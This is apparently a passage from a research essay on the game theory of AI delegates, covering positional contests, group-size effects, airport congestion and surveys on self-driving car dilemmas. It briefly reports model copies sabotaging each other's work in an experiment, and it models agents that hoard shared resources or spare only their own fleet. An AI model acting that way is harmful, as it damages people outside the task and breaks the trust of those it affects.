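Testing for dominance requires knowing what each kind of delegate earns against every other kind. The closest thing to a table of those payoffs comes from *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), which uses a dataset of more than 580,000 decisions by 13 language models in three kinds of game: dividing a sum that can shrink with delay, haggling over a price, and persuading a buyer that a product is good. In their setup, two principals, Alice and Bob, each choose one of the available models to act for them, knowing how each pairing performs. Shapira and colleagues calculate the equilibrium of that choice under different market rules, such as whether the agents may exchange messages and whether there is a fixed last round.

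A regulator picks the rules to make the two payoffs as equal as possible. In the main example, four models are available, and under the fairest rules Alice gets 0.49 and Bob 0.50. Then Alice releases a fifth model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it, and the fairness score would fall from 1.00 to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules that score 0.990. Neither principal uses the new model under these rules, but its release has raised Alice's payoff to 0.52 and lowered Bob's to 0.46. This unused model is the "poisoned apple" of the title. Across more than 50,000 simulated choices of this kind, new models often helped one principal and harmed the other, and in about a third of those cases neither principal used the new model.

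The example also shows that the best delegate can depend on the rules of the market, since Alice chooses the fifth model under one set of rules but not under another. A claim that self-serving delegates earn more would likewise have to specify the task and the rules. The models that Shapira and colleagues compare differ in unknown ways, including in skill and disposition. Researchers could measure the payoffs that premise 2 is about by applying the same method to a single model with several settings of λ.

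The next table lists what each experiment compares and which quantity the comparison can inform.

| Experiment | What it compares | What the result can inform |
|---|---|---|
| Project Deal, instructions | Aggressive bargaining with all other instructions, as participants chose them | Gain from toughness in one market |
| Project Deal, models | Opus with Haiku, assigned by chance | Gain from a more capable model |
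| Project Swap | Models and instructions on the same trading floors | Size of the model's effect relative to the instructions' |
| *Advancing AI Negotiations* | Prompts with more or less warmth and dominance | Gain from manner and toughness against one field of opponents |
| Zhu and colleagues | Three forms of AI help, and play without help | Effect of replacing people with agents |
| Paliskara and colleagues | One agent per user with one agent for all | Loss from separate agents, whatever its cause |
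| Huang and colleagues | Pairs of self-interested agents with pairs of prosocial ones | Loss when all switch |
| Shapira and colleagues | Pairings of different models | Best choice of model under given rules |

None of these results establishes that a self-serving delegate is the dominant choice. The support for that claim is strongest where an agent can take a shared resource without anyone's consent, as in the flooded job queue, but even there it is only inferred. Where the other side has to agree to a deal, bargaining hard seems to bring a modest gain at most, and the contest between three programmers' agents suggests that it can also end in stalemate.

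If the gain from self-serving behaviour is small and the gain from a better model is large, most principals will choose the more capable model, whatever its disposition. Suppose the most capable model's considerate behaviour costs its user $1 per sale, but its greater skill earns the user $2.68 more per sale than the alternative would. The user is still $1.68 better off per sale, so the considerate model wins the market until a competitor offers equal skill without the consideration.

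## Contests in which better delegates only shift rank

Some of the advantages a delegate wins for its principal are positional, meaning they come from getting ahead of others and leave them worse off. When a hundred people apply for one job, a better application raises one applicant's chance and lowers the others' combined chances by the same amount. The two or three dollars per sale that a stronger model gained in Project Deal were largely positional.

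The unraveling argument fits contests for position better than most dealings, because premise 4 holds almost automatically in them. Suppose a self-serving delegate wins 9 for its principal by taking 1 from each of nine others. If all ten principals switch to such delegates, each gains 9 and loses 9, so nobody is better or worse off. If the self-serving delegate also costs 1 more to run, a principal who switches still gains 8, whatever the others do, but once everyone has switched, each is 1 worse off than before. Schelling describes the case where gains and losses cancel exactly as the limit of the prisoner's dilemma with many players. Adding any cost of competing that is smaller than the private gain turns that case into a real dilemma.

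### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in 1976, and Robert Frank proved in 1985 that people who care about rank spend too much on such goods. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) illustrates the idea with two choices. Most people say they would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would also rather have four weeks of holiday where others have six than two weeks where others have one. Rank matters more for houses than for holidays, so people work too much in order to buy houses that are too large. If rank mattered equally for both, the loss of rank in holidays would offset the gain in houses, and people would not overwork to buy larger houses.

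People can compete for rank without envying each other. Frank points out that a family that spends less on housing than others in its community may have to send its children to below-average schools. Likewise, principals who care nothing for status may still compete for a contract that only one of them can get.

### A contest for one prize

Suppose that two principals compete for a contract worth 100. Their delegates spend money on the bids, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. If one delegate spends x and the other spends y, the first principal's expected payoff is

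100 × x/(x + y) − x.

Spending a little more raises a principal's expected winnings at a rate of 100y/(x + y)², so a self-serving delegate keeps spending until that rate falls to 1. If both delegates do this, x equals y and 100/(4x) = 1, so each spends 25. Each principal still has an even chance of the prize, worth 50, but nets only 25. If both delegates had spent the same token amount, each principal would have had the same chance and kept almost all of the 50.

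With n contestants and a prize of V, the same reasoning gives

spending by each = V(n − 1)/n², and total spending = V(n − 1)/n.

| Contestants | Spending by each | Total spending | Net payoff for each | Payoff with only token spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 | 1 |

Each contestant spends less as the field grows, but together they use up nearly the whole prize.

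A cooperative delegate spends less because it gives some weight to the rival's loss. With disposition λ, it behaves as if the prize were worth only 100 × (1 − λ). Two delegates with λ = 0.5 therefore spend 12.5 each, and their principals net 37.5. If only one delegate is cooperative, it spends 11.1 against the other's 22.2 and wins a third of the time. The principal's payoffs are then as follows:

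| Own delegate | Rival λ = 0 | Rival λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | **25** | **44.4** |
| λ = 0.5 | 22.2 | 37.5 |

A self-serving delegate earns more against either kind of rival, so choosing a delegate for this contest is a prisoner's dilemma. The table's payoffs apply when each delegate knows the other's disposition and adjusts its spending. If neither can see the other's disposition and each spends what it would against its own kind, a self-serving delegate facing a cooperative one earns 41.7 and the cooperative one earns 20.8, so the payoffs still rank in the same order. Contestants also have few ways to punish a self-serving rival, since they compete for the same prize and need not trade with each other.

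Cheaper delegates do not reduce the waste in this model. If AI halves the cost of each unit of effort, each delegate puts in twice as much effort and still spends 25.

### Hockey helmets

Schelling's hockey players were in a contest of this kind if, as many of them believed, a helmet made a player less effective. A player without a helmet then gains a slight edge over opponents who wear one. If everyone plays without one, nobody has an edge and they all still risk injury. One player told Newsweek in 1969 that going without was foolish, but that if the league required helmets, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". According to a column about Schelling in the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favour such a rule when they vote in secret. A player can vote for the rule and still play without a helmet without contradicting himself, because only the rule changes what his opponents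 wear.

Without a rule, people may not act on their good intentions. After the Boston hockey player Teddy Green suffered a brain injury, his teammate Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing a helmet. According to Schelling, Boston television viewers knew that Awrey didn't wear one.

A rule can also change how a choice looks to others. The Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity for hockey players' reluctance to wear helmets. Schelling notes that a player who chooses to wear a helmet may seem cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires.

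### Lawyers in arbitration

Contests between lawyers provide evidence from real disputes. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, studied pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and fire unions from 1978 to 1995. Each side proposed a pay rise, and an arbitrator had to pick one of the two proposals. In 814 cases, the employer won this often:

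| | Union without a lawyer | Union with a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer without a lawyer** | 41% | 19% |
| **Employer with a lawyer** | 71% | 45% |

A lawyer helped either side greatly against an unrepresented opponent, but results were similar whether both sides had lawyers or neither did. After allowing for the size of the offers, Ashenfelter and colleagues estimated that a lawyer raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. Fees were about $5,000 for a union and up to $15,000 for an employer. A permanent 1% rise for one officer was worth $2,000 to $3,000, so a lawyer was a good investment even for a group of five to ten employees.

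The parties took years to reach the outcome that the prisoner's dilemma predicts. Both sides had lawyers in 30% of cases in 1978 and in 67% of cases from 1990 to 1995. By the end, each side used a lawyer in about 90% of cases. Some unions and employers elsewhere have escaped the contest by agreeing to a faster form of arbitration that usually bars lawyers.

Lawyers were not randomly assigned, so differences between the two sides' cases may have affected both the hiring and the result. The comparison is also between having a lawyer and having none, so it provides more evidence about escalation in general than about how considerate a lawyer is.

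Other disputes show a similar pattern of wins, but the incentives to hire a lawyer are not always the same. When Pittsburgh courts sent civil claims to arbitrators, plaintiffs received 60% of what they claimed if neither side had a lawyer, 82% if only they had one, 24% if only the defendant had one, and 65% if both did. If the plaintiff's lawyer takes a third of the award, the plaintiff keeps 55% of the claim when only they have a lawyer and 43% when both sides do. Hiring a lawyer then pays for the plaintiff only if the defendant has one, so premise 2 fails for plaintiffs. But a defendant who hires first cuts the award from 60% to 24% of the claim, which gives the plaintiff good reason to hire one too.

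### Job applications written by AI

*Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (Frank, 2008) gives the example of job candidates who start wearing expensive tailored suits and so change the standard by which employers judge everyone else's clothes. AI can change the standard for cover letters in the same way. A tool that drafts a letter for its user to send is not quite a delegate, but its user competes for the same jobs as people whose delegates apply for them.

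*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short-term work. A language model scored how closely each application fitted the job advertisement. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, making an application one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $25.67. In 2024, the equivalent reduction was only $14.85. Tailoring also stopped predicting whether the worker would finish the job with a five-star rating.

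The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, while the time applicants spent on each one fell from about 1.5 minutes to 1.1. Multiplying the two suggests that applicants' total time per job rose from roughly 43 minutes to 68. Other changes may have brought in some of the extra applicants, but the figures fit the model's prediction that making it easier to apply need not reduce the total effort applicants put in.

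In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same site after it gave some members a tool that wrote a tailored letter at one click. Access to the tool raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by an estimated 5%, though this result is fragile. The link between tailoring and hearing back weakened by 52% overall, and by 36% even for letters written without the tool, so people who still wrote their own letters gained less from tailoring them. Employers relied more on work histories, which may make it harder for newcomers to get started. The shares of jobs that led to an interview or a hire did not noticeably change, and neither did pay.

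A better delegate may not even help the person who uses it. In *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interview invitations. In the contest formula, spending more always improves a contestant's odds, but employers can stop rewarding something once it becomes easy to produce.

### Telling the two kinds of competition apart

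A test of whether competition is positional or productive is how the principals would fare if every delegate became equally less aggressive. If they would all be worse off, the competition was producing something for them, and if none would be worse off, it was only shifting rank.

Bargaining over the price of the folding bike is positional by this test, because both delegates could give way a little sooner and still settle on $65, with less haggling and less risk of deadlock. Searching for better matches is productive, because people would generally end up with worse suppliers or books if every delegate searched half as thoroughly. But racing to reserve the same restaurant table is positional even when it is part of a search.

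Job applications fall in between. If all applicants spent slightly less time on their letters, employers could probably still rank them in much the same order. But if everyone could send an equally good letter without effort, employers would lose information that helps them choose well. The test therefore has to specify how much the delegates reduce their effort, because a useful contest can still involve too much of it.

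The test also leaves out anyone who is not a principal, such as the customers of sellers whose delegates stop competing on price. In some wasteful contests, the winners would be worse off if everyone showed restraint. In the model of status spending in *Cardinal Sins?*, the choices that maximise total welfare can leave the rich worse off than competing for status does. Principals who usually win may therefore oppose a rule that would help the group as a whole.

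### When contests are worth their cost

A contest can create value if the effort produces something useful or if it matters who wins. Frank has compared aspiring hedge fund managers to newcomers in a crowded gold field, who mostly find gold that others would have found anyway. A critic at the Cato Institute replied that a slightly more talented manager can add hundreds of millions of dollars to a large organisation's profits, as Frank himself had testified. Both can be right, because who runs a company may affect how much it produces, even though who finds the gold doesn't affect how much there is.

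On Freelancer.com, the old contest did help employers find better workers. Galdin and Silbert estimated that employers valued a worker at the 80th percentile of ability $97 more than one at the 20th. Tailored letters helped employers tell the two apart, and writing them took all the applicants for a job about 43 minutes in total. In a simulation where letters took no effort to write and revealed nothing about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The combined gains of workers and employers fell by 1%, even though the simulation counted the saved effort as a benefit.

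Letters revealed ability because able workers found it easier to write good ones. The economist Bo Cowgill, discussing the study *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, said that AI flattens the differences between candidates under some conditions and reveals skill more sharply under others. The differences should shrink if AI helps weak candidates most and grow if it helps strong ones most. Cui and colleagues found that on Freelancer.com, AI helped workers more if their earlier letters had been less tailored.

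The time that workers spent on an application still predicted good work after AI arrived, but employers could no longer infer that time from how well the letter fitted the job. Among workers who used the one-click tool, spending about three more minutes editing the draft was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of a job offer, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. Workers may have edited more carefully when a job suited them, so editing may not explain all of the difference.

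## Group size and principals who bear the harm of their own agents

According to premise 4, most of the harm a self-serving delegate does falls on people other than its principal. This is almost always true in a contest for a single prize. In other markets, it depends on how many people bear the harm and how many of the affected agents belong to the delegate's principal. A household with one shopping agent hardly notices the congestion its agent adds to a market, but a company that ran half the agents there would bear much of that congestion through its other agents.

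### Olson's argument

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson asked when people will contribute to something that benefits a whole group. Using a cooperative delegate is a contribution of this kind, because the principal gives up a gain to spare others a loss. Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". In a larger group, each member gets a smaller fraction of the benefit, one member or a few are less likely to gain enough to make providing it worthwhile, and organising everyone is harder.

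A member will act alone if their share of the group's benefit is worth more than the cost of acting. Suppose lobbying for a property tax cut costs $10,000 and saves ten owners $50,000 in total. An owner will then lobby alone if they receive more than a fifth of the savings. If all ten own the same amount, each saves $5,000 and nobody lobbies. If one of them owns 30% of the property, that owner saves $15,000 and lobbies alone. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". The other nine owners get their tax cut for nothing, which he described as the exploitation of the great by the small.

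At the other extreme, Olson described latent groups, which are so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. He expected them to provide nothing unless members were coerced or contributors received a separate reward.

The ten principals with one delegate each are even further from being a privileged group than ten equal property owners are. A cooperative delegate spares each of the nine other principals a harm of 1, but its own principal gets none of the benefit.

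### Benefits that members divide and benefits that all enjoy

Olson knew that newcomers do not always reduce what existing members get. He called a tax cut an inclusive good, because it is worth as much to each owner when more owners qualify. A price that firms hold up together is an exclusive good, since they lose sales to every new competitor. He still expected large groups to fail, because he assumed that the goods they want usually cost more than any one member would gain.

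Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, showed that even within Olson's framework, larger groups provide more of an inclusive good and less of an exclusive one. Olson could still be right that larger groups fall further short of the ideal amount of an inclusive good, because that amount also rises with each new member.

The sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, illustrated the difference with purchases for a shared computer. If one member of a department buys a $500 terminal that everyone may use, the members divide the benefit. Oliver and Marwell calculated that someone in a department of 10 would buy one only if full access were worth more than $5,000 to them, or more than $50,000 in a department of 100.

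A connection to an international network costs the same however many people use it. Suppose one user in a hundred has both the interest and the funds to pay for it alone. An installation with 10 users then has about a 10% chance of getting connected, one with 100 users has a 63% chance, and one with 1,000 is almost certain to get connected. A larger group may also need fewer contributors. Suppose users want to buy a $125 program together and are willing to give $5 each on average, but a few would give much more. A group of 100 needs at least 15 contributors, a group of 1,000 at least 9, and a group of 10,000 at least 7, because larger groups contain more unusually generous users.

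Size can be an advantage even when members have to divide the benefit. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) models groups that compete for a prize, where each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Members of a larger group each do less. But if the burden of an extra hour's work grows more than in proportion to the hours already worked, spreading the work over more people raises the group's total effort, and the larger group wins more often. Each of its members still ends up with less than a member of a smaller group when the prize has to be split.

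The same distinction applies to the harm that delegates do. Suppose a self-serving delegate gains 3 for its principal and does harm of 12, divided equally among everyone in the market, including that principal. The delegate is not worth having in a market of three principals, where each bears 4, but it is in a market of ten, where each bears 1.2. Hoarding restaurant tables is roughly like this, because the same number of missing tables affects each diner less in a larger town. But a delegate that posts fake reviews misleads every reader of the site, however many there are. If it gains 3 for its principal but does harm of 4 to each reader, including that principal, it is not worth having in a market of any size.

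### Experiments with groups of up to 100

*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) tested the effect of group size in 87 experiments with 1,908 participants. In each of ten rounds, everyone in a group of 4, 10, 40 or 100 received 50 tokens. A kept token was worth 1 cent to its owner, while a token put in the group account paid every member, including the giver, 0.3 cents in some groups and 0.75 cents in others. In groups of every size, participants therefore earned the most by keeping all their tokens, whatever the others did. Most participants were students who earned course credit and had several days for each round, so an experiment lasted several weeks. Ten experiments paid cash, and each took place in a single session.

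When a token paid each member 0.3 cents, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75 cents, group size made no clear difference. When Isaac and colleagues lowered the return to 0.03 cents in groups of 40, contributions fell substantially over the rounds. An earlier study by Isaac and Walker also found more free riding in larger groups only when the larger size reduced each member's return from a token.

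These results fit a simple pattern in the ratio of what a token brought the other members to what it cost the giver. The ratio was below 4 in all the groups that contributed little: 1.3 for groups of 4 and 3.9 for groups of 10 at the 0.3-cent return, and 1.2 for groups of 40 at the lowest return. It was at least 9 in all the groups that contributed more. For the ten principals the ratio is 3, since a cooperative delegate leaves its principal 3 worse off and spares the others a total of 9, so they would be among the groups that contributed little.

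In the last round with groups of 100, between 35% and 40% of participants gave nothing, while 15% to 20% gave everything. Those counted as giving nothing include people who failed to log in, because the program recorded their contribution as zero. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports similar experiments, in which groups of up to 100 were as good as small groups at providing a common good, although a single contribution made almost no difference.

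So Olson's prediction about large groups is too pessimistic as a description of people. The experiments are evidence against premise 1, that people choose by their own payoff, but not against premise 4, because the participants who contributed still lost money by doing so.

### One principal with several agents

A principal can also bear more of the harm by running more of the agents. Let one principal run k of the ten agents in the base example and collect all their payoffs. Making one of them self-serving still gains 3, but it now takes 1 from each of the principal's k − 1 other agents. The net gain is

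3 − (k − 1) = 4 − k.

Switching an agent therefore benefits a principal who runs one, two or three agents, makes no difference to one who runs four, and hurts one who runs five or more. Olson's rule gives the same threshold. A principal who restrains an agent gives up 3 and spares the other nine agents a total loss of 9, so restraint benefits a principal who gets more than a third of that 9. A principal with five agents gets four ninths, because four of the other nine agents belong to that principal.

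Suppose one principal runs five agents and five others run one each. The large principal keeps all five cooperative, and the small ones all switch. Each self-serving agent then earns 9 and each cooperative one earns 5. Unraveling stops halfway because the large principal gets 25 by cooperating and would get only 20 if it switched its five agents too. It still gets only half of the 50 it would get if everyone cooperated, while the small principals lose just 1 each, a pattern Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small.

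| Who runs the ten agents | Self-serving agents | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ten principals with one each | 10 | 40 |
| Five principals with two each | 10 | 40 |
| One principal with five, five with one each | 5 | 70 |
| Two principals with five each | 0 | 100 |

Concentrating the agents among fewer principals has no effect in this example until one of them passes the threshold. Five principals with two agents each do as badly as ten with one each.

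The large principal also has a reason to pay the small ones to return to cooperative agents. Each small principal who does so gives up 3 and saves the large principal's five agents a total of 5. If the large principal pays each of them 4, it ends up with 50 − 20 = 30 instead of 25, and they get 14 each instead of 9. But it would need a way to check that their agents had changed.

In a larger market, the number of agents a principal must run before it gains from restraint depends on whether the harm from each self-serving agent is divided among the others. If there are a thousand agents and each self-serving one still takes 1 from every other, a principal needs to run only five. If the same total harm of 9 is spread over the 999 others, it needs to run 335. A principal with many agents may therefore still bear too little of the harm to gain from restraint.

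### Airlines that delay their own flights

The closest real measurements of this effect come from airports. An airline that adds a flight at a busy hour delays other flights, and many of those are its own if it is the airport's main carrier.

Brueckner (2002) worked out in *Airport congestion when carriers have market power* that an airline with an airport to itself takes into account all the delay its flights cause. When several airlines share an airport and each treats the others' schedules as given, each counts only the delay to its own flights. With four equal airlines, each ignores three quarters of the delay that an extra flight causes. A toll that corrects this would charge a large airline less per flight than a small one, because the large airline already bears more of the delay it causes.

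If this is right, of two airports with equal traffic, the one with a dominant airline should have fewer delays. Brueckner found this pattern in a sample of the 25 most congested airports, though he called his evidence "rudimentary". *Network Effects, Congestion Externalities, and Air Traffic Delays* (Mayer and Sinai, 2003) reports a much larger test, using data on more than 66 million US flights between 1988 and 2000. It measured how much longer each flight took than the shortest feasible time on its route. When an airport's concentration (an index of how far a few airlines dominate it) was 20 percentage points higher, flights took 0.3 to 1.4 minutes less. The size of the reduction depends on whether the calculation allows for lasting differences between airports.

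Mayer and Sinai also found a much larger effect. Flights from an airline's hub, the airport where its passengers change planes, took up to 7.2 minutes longer than flights from other airports, and flights to a hub took up to 4.5 minutes longer. The hub airline itself bore most of this extra time. It schedules its flights close together so that passengers can make connections quickly, and accepts the queues that result. Mayer and Sinai conclude that much of the delay at hubs does not harm others, and that a well-designed congestion tax might change flight patterns there only a little.

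Daniel (1995) had reached a different view in *Congestion Pricing and Capacity of Large Hub Airports*, which examined the timing of flights at Minneapolis–St. Paul. Brueckner explains in *The Economics of Airport Congestion* that a hub airline that took account of its own delays should, in Daniel's model, spread its flights fairly evenly, but the actual peaks were too sharp for that. Daniel concluded that the airline behaved as if it were one of many tiny carriers, and he and Katherine Harback reached the same conclusion in a later study. The proposed reason is that small rivals fill any space the hub airline leaves at the busiest times, so scheduling fewer flights then does not shorten the queue.

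Mayer and Sinai's data cast doubt on this reason. Other airlines' flights were not concentrated in the hub airline's peaks (the correlation was −0.05). An airline might also count all of the delay and still schedule sharp peaks because quick connections are worth it. But neither kind of test shows what an airline would do if only its share of flights changed.

Both theories can be right under different conditions. Brueckner and Van Dender derived both results from a single model in *Atomistic Congestion Tolls at Concentrated Airports*. Large airlines take account of the delays they cause themselves when they face other large airlines, but a leader facing small competitive airlines has no reason to do so, at least when passengers see the airlines' flights as close substitutes.

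The disagreement affects how high tolls should be. According to Resources for the Future's *Using the Price System to Reduce Airport Congestion*, Daniel's model implies an average charge of about $1,000 per flight at Minneapolis–St. Paul, in 2007 dollars, falling to about $360 once airlines have moved flights to quieter hours. The charges would be somewhat smaller if airlines already accounted for part of the delay. In *Pricing the major US hub airports* (2009), Daniel estimated that tolls at 27 airports would save $3–5 million a day and that the gains would be substantial under either theory. But he warned that charging the full toll to airlines that already account for their own delays would be a costly mistake.

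Small rivals could undo restraint among AI delegates in the same way. The principal with five agents gives up 3 by keeping one of them cooperative and spares its other four a loss of 4. If outsiders' agents take the opportunities the cooperative agent leaves and bring back more than a quarter of that loss, the principal loses more through restraint than it gains. This is a danger with restaurant tables, since another agent can hoard any table that one agent leaves free.

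### Fleets of delegates

The k-agent calculation applies to a firm that runs many agents for itself, such as a delivery company with a fleet of self-driving vans, but not directly to a supplier whose agents each work for a different customer. Each customer still gains 3 from a self-serving delegate, and the supplier bears the harm to its other customers only if the harm leads them to pay less or leave.

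Common ownership is also not enough to keep agents from harming each other. The three copies of one model that sabotaged each other's work in Anthropic's experiment had the same maker, but each pursued its own task. A firm has to instruct its agents to account for the losses they cause elsewhere in its fleet, and give them the information to do so.

If the agents can recognise one another, the firm can earn more by having its five agents spare only each other than by having them spare everyone. Suppose they take 1 from each of the five outsiders' agents and still gain 3 apiece, while the outsiders' agents harm everyone as before. Each of the firm's agents then earns 10 + 3 − 5 = 8, up from 5 under general restraint. Each outsider earns 10 + 3 − 4 − 5 = 4, the same as if unraveling were complete. An airline cannot do this with a runway queue, which delays whoever is in it, but software that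 books tables or sends requests could easily treat its own fleet differently.

Concentration can also harm customers. In the market where two firms chose quantities, each made 40 units and sold them at a price of 40. Each extra unit lowered the price the other firm received. A single owner of both firms would bear that loss herself, so she would cut total output from 80 units to 60, raising the price to 60. Total profits would rise from 3,200 to 3,600, and customers would lose 1,400. Olson used the same logic to explain when a firm holds back output for the good of its industry. If cutting the industry's output by 1% raises the price by 4%, a firm with no production costs holds back output only if it has at least a quarter of the sales.

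An airline with market power may schedule too many flights because it ignores delays to its rivals, but it also has a reason to schedule too few, since scarce seats raise fares. Either effect can be larger. Silva and Verhoef (2013) describe pricing under market power as a second distortion on top of congestion. Brueckner therefore suggests an airport toll for the delays and a separate subsidy in each market to offset the high fares. A toll alone could make things worse by removing flights where there are already too few.

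## Do people choose self-serving machines? Self-driving cars and delegation experiments

According to premise 1, principals choose their delegate's disposition based on their own payoff. Much of the evidence on this concerns self-driving cars, which may have to harm either their passengers or people on the road. In other experiments, people instruct or pick a machine to act for them in tasks where selfishness or dishonesty benefits them.

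### Six surveys about sacrificing passengers

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys with a total of 1,928 participants in the United States. Participants read about crashes in which a self-driving car cannot avoid killing someone. A casualty-minimising car kills as few people as possible, even if its own passengers die. A self-protective car saves its passengers, however many other people die. On the λ scale used for other delegates, a car that sacrifices one passenger to save n pedestrians has a λ above 1/n, and a self-protective car has a λ of about zero.

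In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. Fewer, 67%, expected cars to actually work this way. The second survey, with 451 participants, varied the number of pedestrians. Only 23% approved of sacrificing a passenger to save one pedestrian, but support was already strong when the sacrifice saved five.

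In Bonnefon and colleagues' third survey, 259 participants imagined themselves in the car, some of them with a family member. Even those who imagined a relative dying with them rated the sacrifice as more moral than not. But their median likelihood of buying the casualty-minimising car was 19 on a scale of 1 to 100, compared with 50 for the self-protective one.

The fourth survey asked 267 participants to divide 100 points among several programs three times, according to how moral each program was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars having it, and how likely they were to buy it. A program that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and only 33 for likelihood of purchase. A program that killed a pedestrian to save ten people received significantly more points for likelihood of purchase. Participants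 were therefore reluctant to buy the first program because they would be the one killed, not because it killed one person to save ten.

The last two surveys were about regulation. Most of the 376 participants in the fifth thought self-sacrifice was moral, but on average they did not want the law to require it, even when a car could save ten people. Among the 393 participants in the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it. Hockey players wanted a helmet rule even though they did not wear helmets without one, but most of these participants did not want a rule requiring self-sacrifice.

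### The dilemma and the cost of a rule

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because everyone would be better off if all cars minimised casualties, yet each person is tempted to ride in one that does not. Suppose that in every unavoidable crash either one passenger or ten pedestrians must die, and that everyone is equally likely to be any of the eleven. A person in such a crash has a 1 in 11 chance of dying if all cars minimise casualties and 10 in 11 if all protect their passengers. But a buyer's own car affects her survival only when she is inside it, so the self-protective car is her best choice whatever other people drive, as premise 2 requires. In a crash, that car saves one person and kills ten, as premise 4 requires.

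From this, Bonnefon and colleagues infer that few people would ride in casualty-minimising cars if both kinds were on sale. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, an ethics article, uses their results to argue against letting people program their own cars and for government leadership.

Bonnefon and colleagues are more cautious about a casualty-minimising rule, because it could delay a technology that might prevent up to 90% of accidents. Suppose that universal use of self-driving cars would cut road deaths from 1,000 to 100, and that adding the rule would result in one more passenger death but ten fewer pedestrian deaths, leaving 91 deaths. If deaths fall in proportion to the number of users, each percentage point of users lost adds about nine deaths, so the rule would do more harm than good if it deterred more than about 1% of users.

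These invented figures also point to a problem for premise 1. Someone who rejects the regulated car and keeps driving manually avoids a very small added risk but gives up a far larger reduction in risk. If participants would really do this, they are not choosing the option that gives them the best chance of survival.

### Rare crashes and changes of perspective

The surveys did not observe actual purchases. Bonnefon and colleagues accept that such crashes are very rare and that their scenarios leave out uncertainty, whereas a real car would have to weigh probabilities of injury. They warn that opinions at the very beginning of a public debate may not last. Real buyers also compare price, comfort and overall safety, so programming that matters on almost no journeys may have little effect on which car they choose.

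The answers also depend on who is in the car. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reads the third survey as showing a slight preference for the casualty-minimising car among participants who imagined riding alone. If so, the low figure for buying it came from concern for relatives. That concern fits premise 1 only if a principal's payoff includes the safety of family. Concern for relatives would not easily explain the gap in the fourth survey, where the question concerned only the car's "own passenger".

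*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports another experiment, in which people took different viewpoints. People who took the passenger's viewpoint were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than people who took the pedestrian's. Still, most of those who took the passenger's viewpoint preferred to sacrifice the passenger.

Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) used the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. In the car version of their task, which *Moral Decision Making* quotes, participants would have a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the law made the car swerve and a 9 in 10 chance if it made the car stay on course. They had to answer "from a purely self-interested perspective", and this kind of reasoning led more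 people to favour saving the larger number. Critics object that the instructions induce selfishness and that the exact odds turn a moral question into a gamble.

That criticism matters less here, because the unraveling argument already assumes self-interest. The exercise gives selfish people a reason to support a rule that binds everyone. But a car buyer knows she will be riding in the car, so thinking behind the veil might make the rule more popular without changing which car she would buy if there were no rule.

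Later work has found both the moral judgement and the temptation to act against it. In interviews for *All things equal*, 17 experts on self-driving cars appealed to saving more lives to explain why they kept or changed their opinions. In *Willingness to take responsibility*, people saw videos or read descriptions of a car that announced what it would do, and could choose to take the wheel. When the car was about to sacrifice the driver to save pedestrians, 88.2% took over. Even among people whose own intention matched the car's, 77.4% did. These choices were hypothetical too, but they point to a weakness of cooperative delegates that doesn't depend on the market, which is that a principal who can override the delegate at the last moment doesn't need to replace it.

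### Driving styles on sale

Drivers can already choose how aggressively a car behaves in ordinary traffic. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives under a person's supervision, has five profiles: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Tesla released Mad Max in October 2025. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* reported that the company promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than in Hurry. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reported that Tesla also shared a social media post about the car weaving through traffic.

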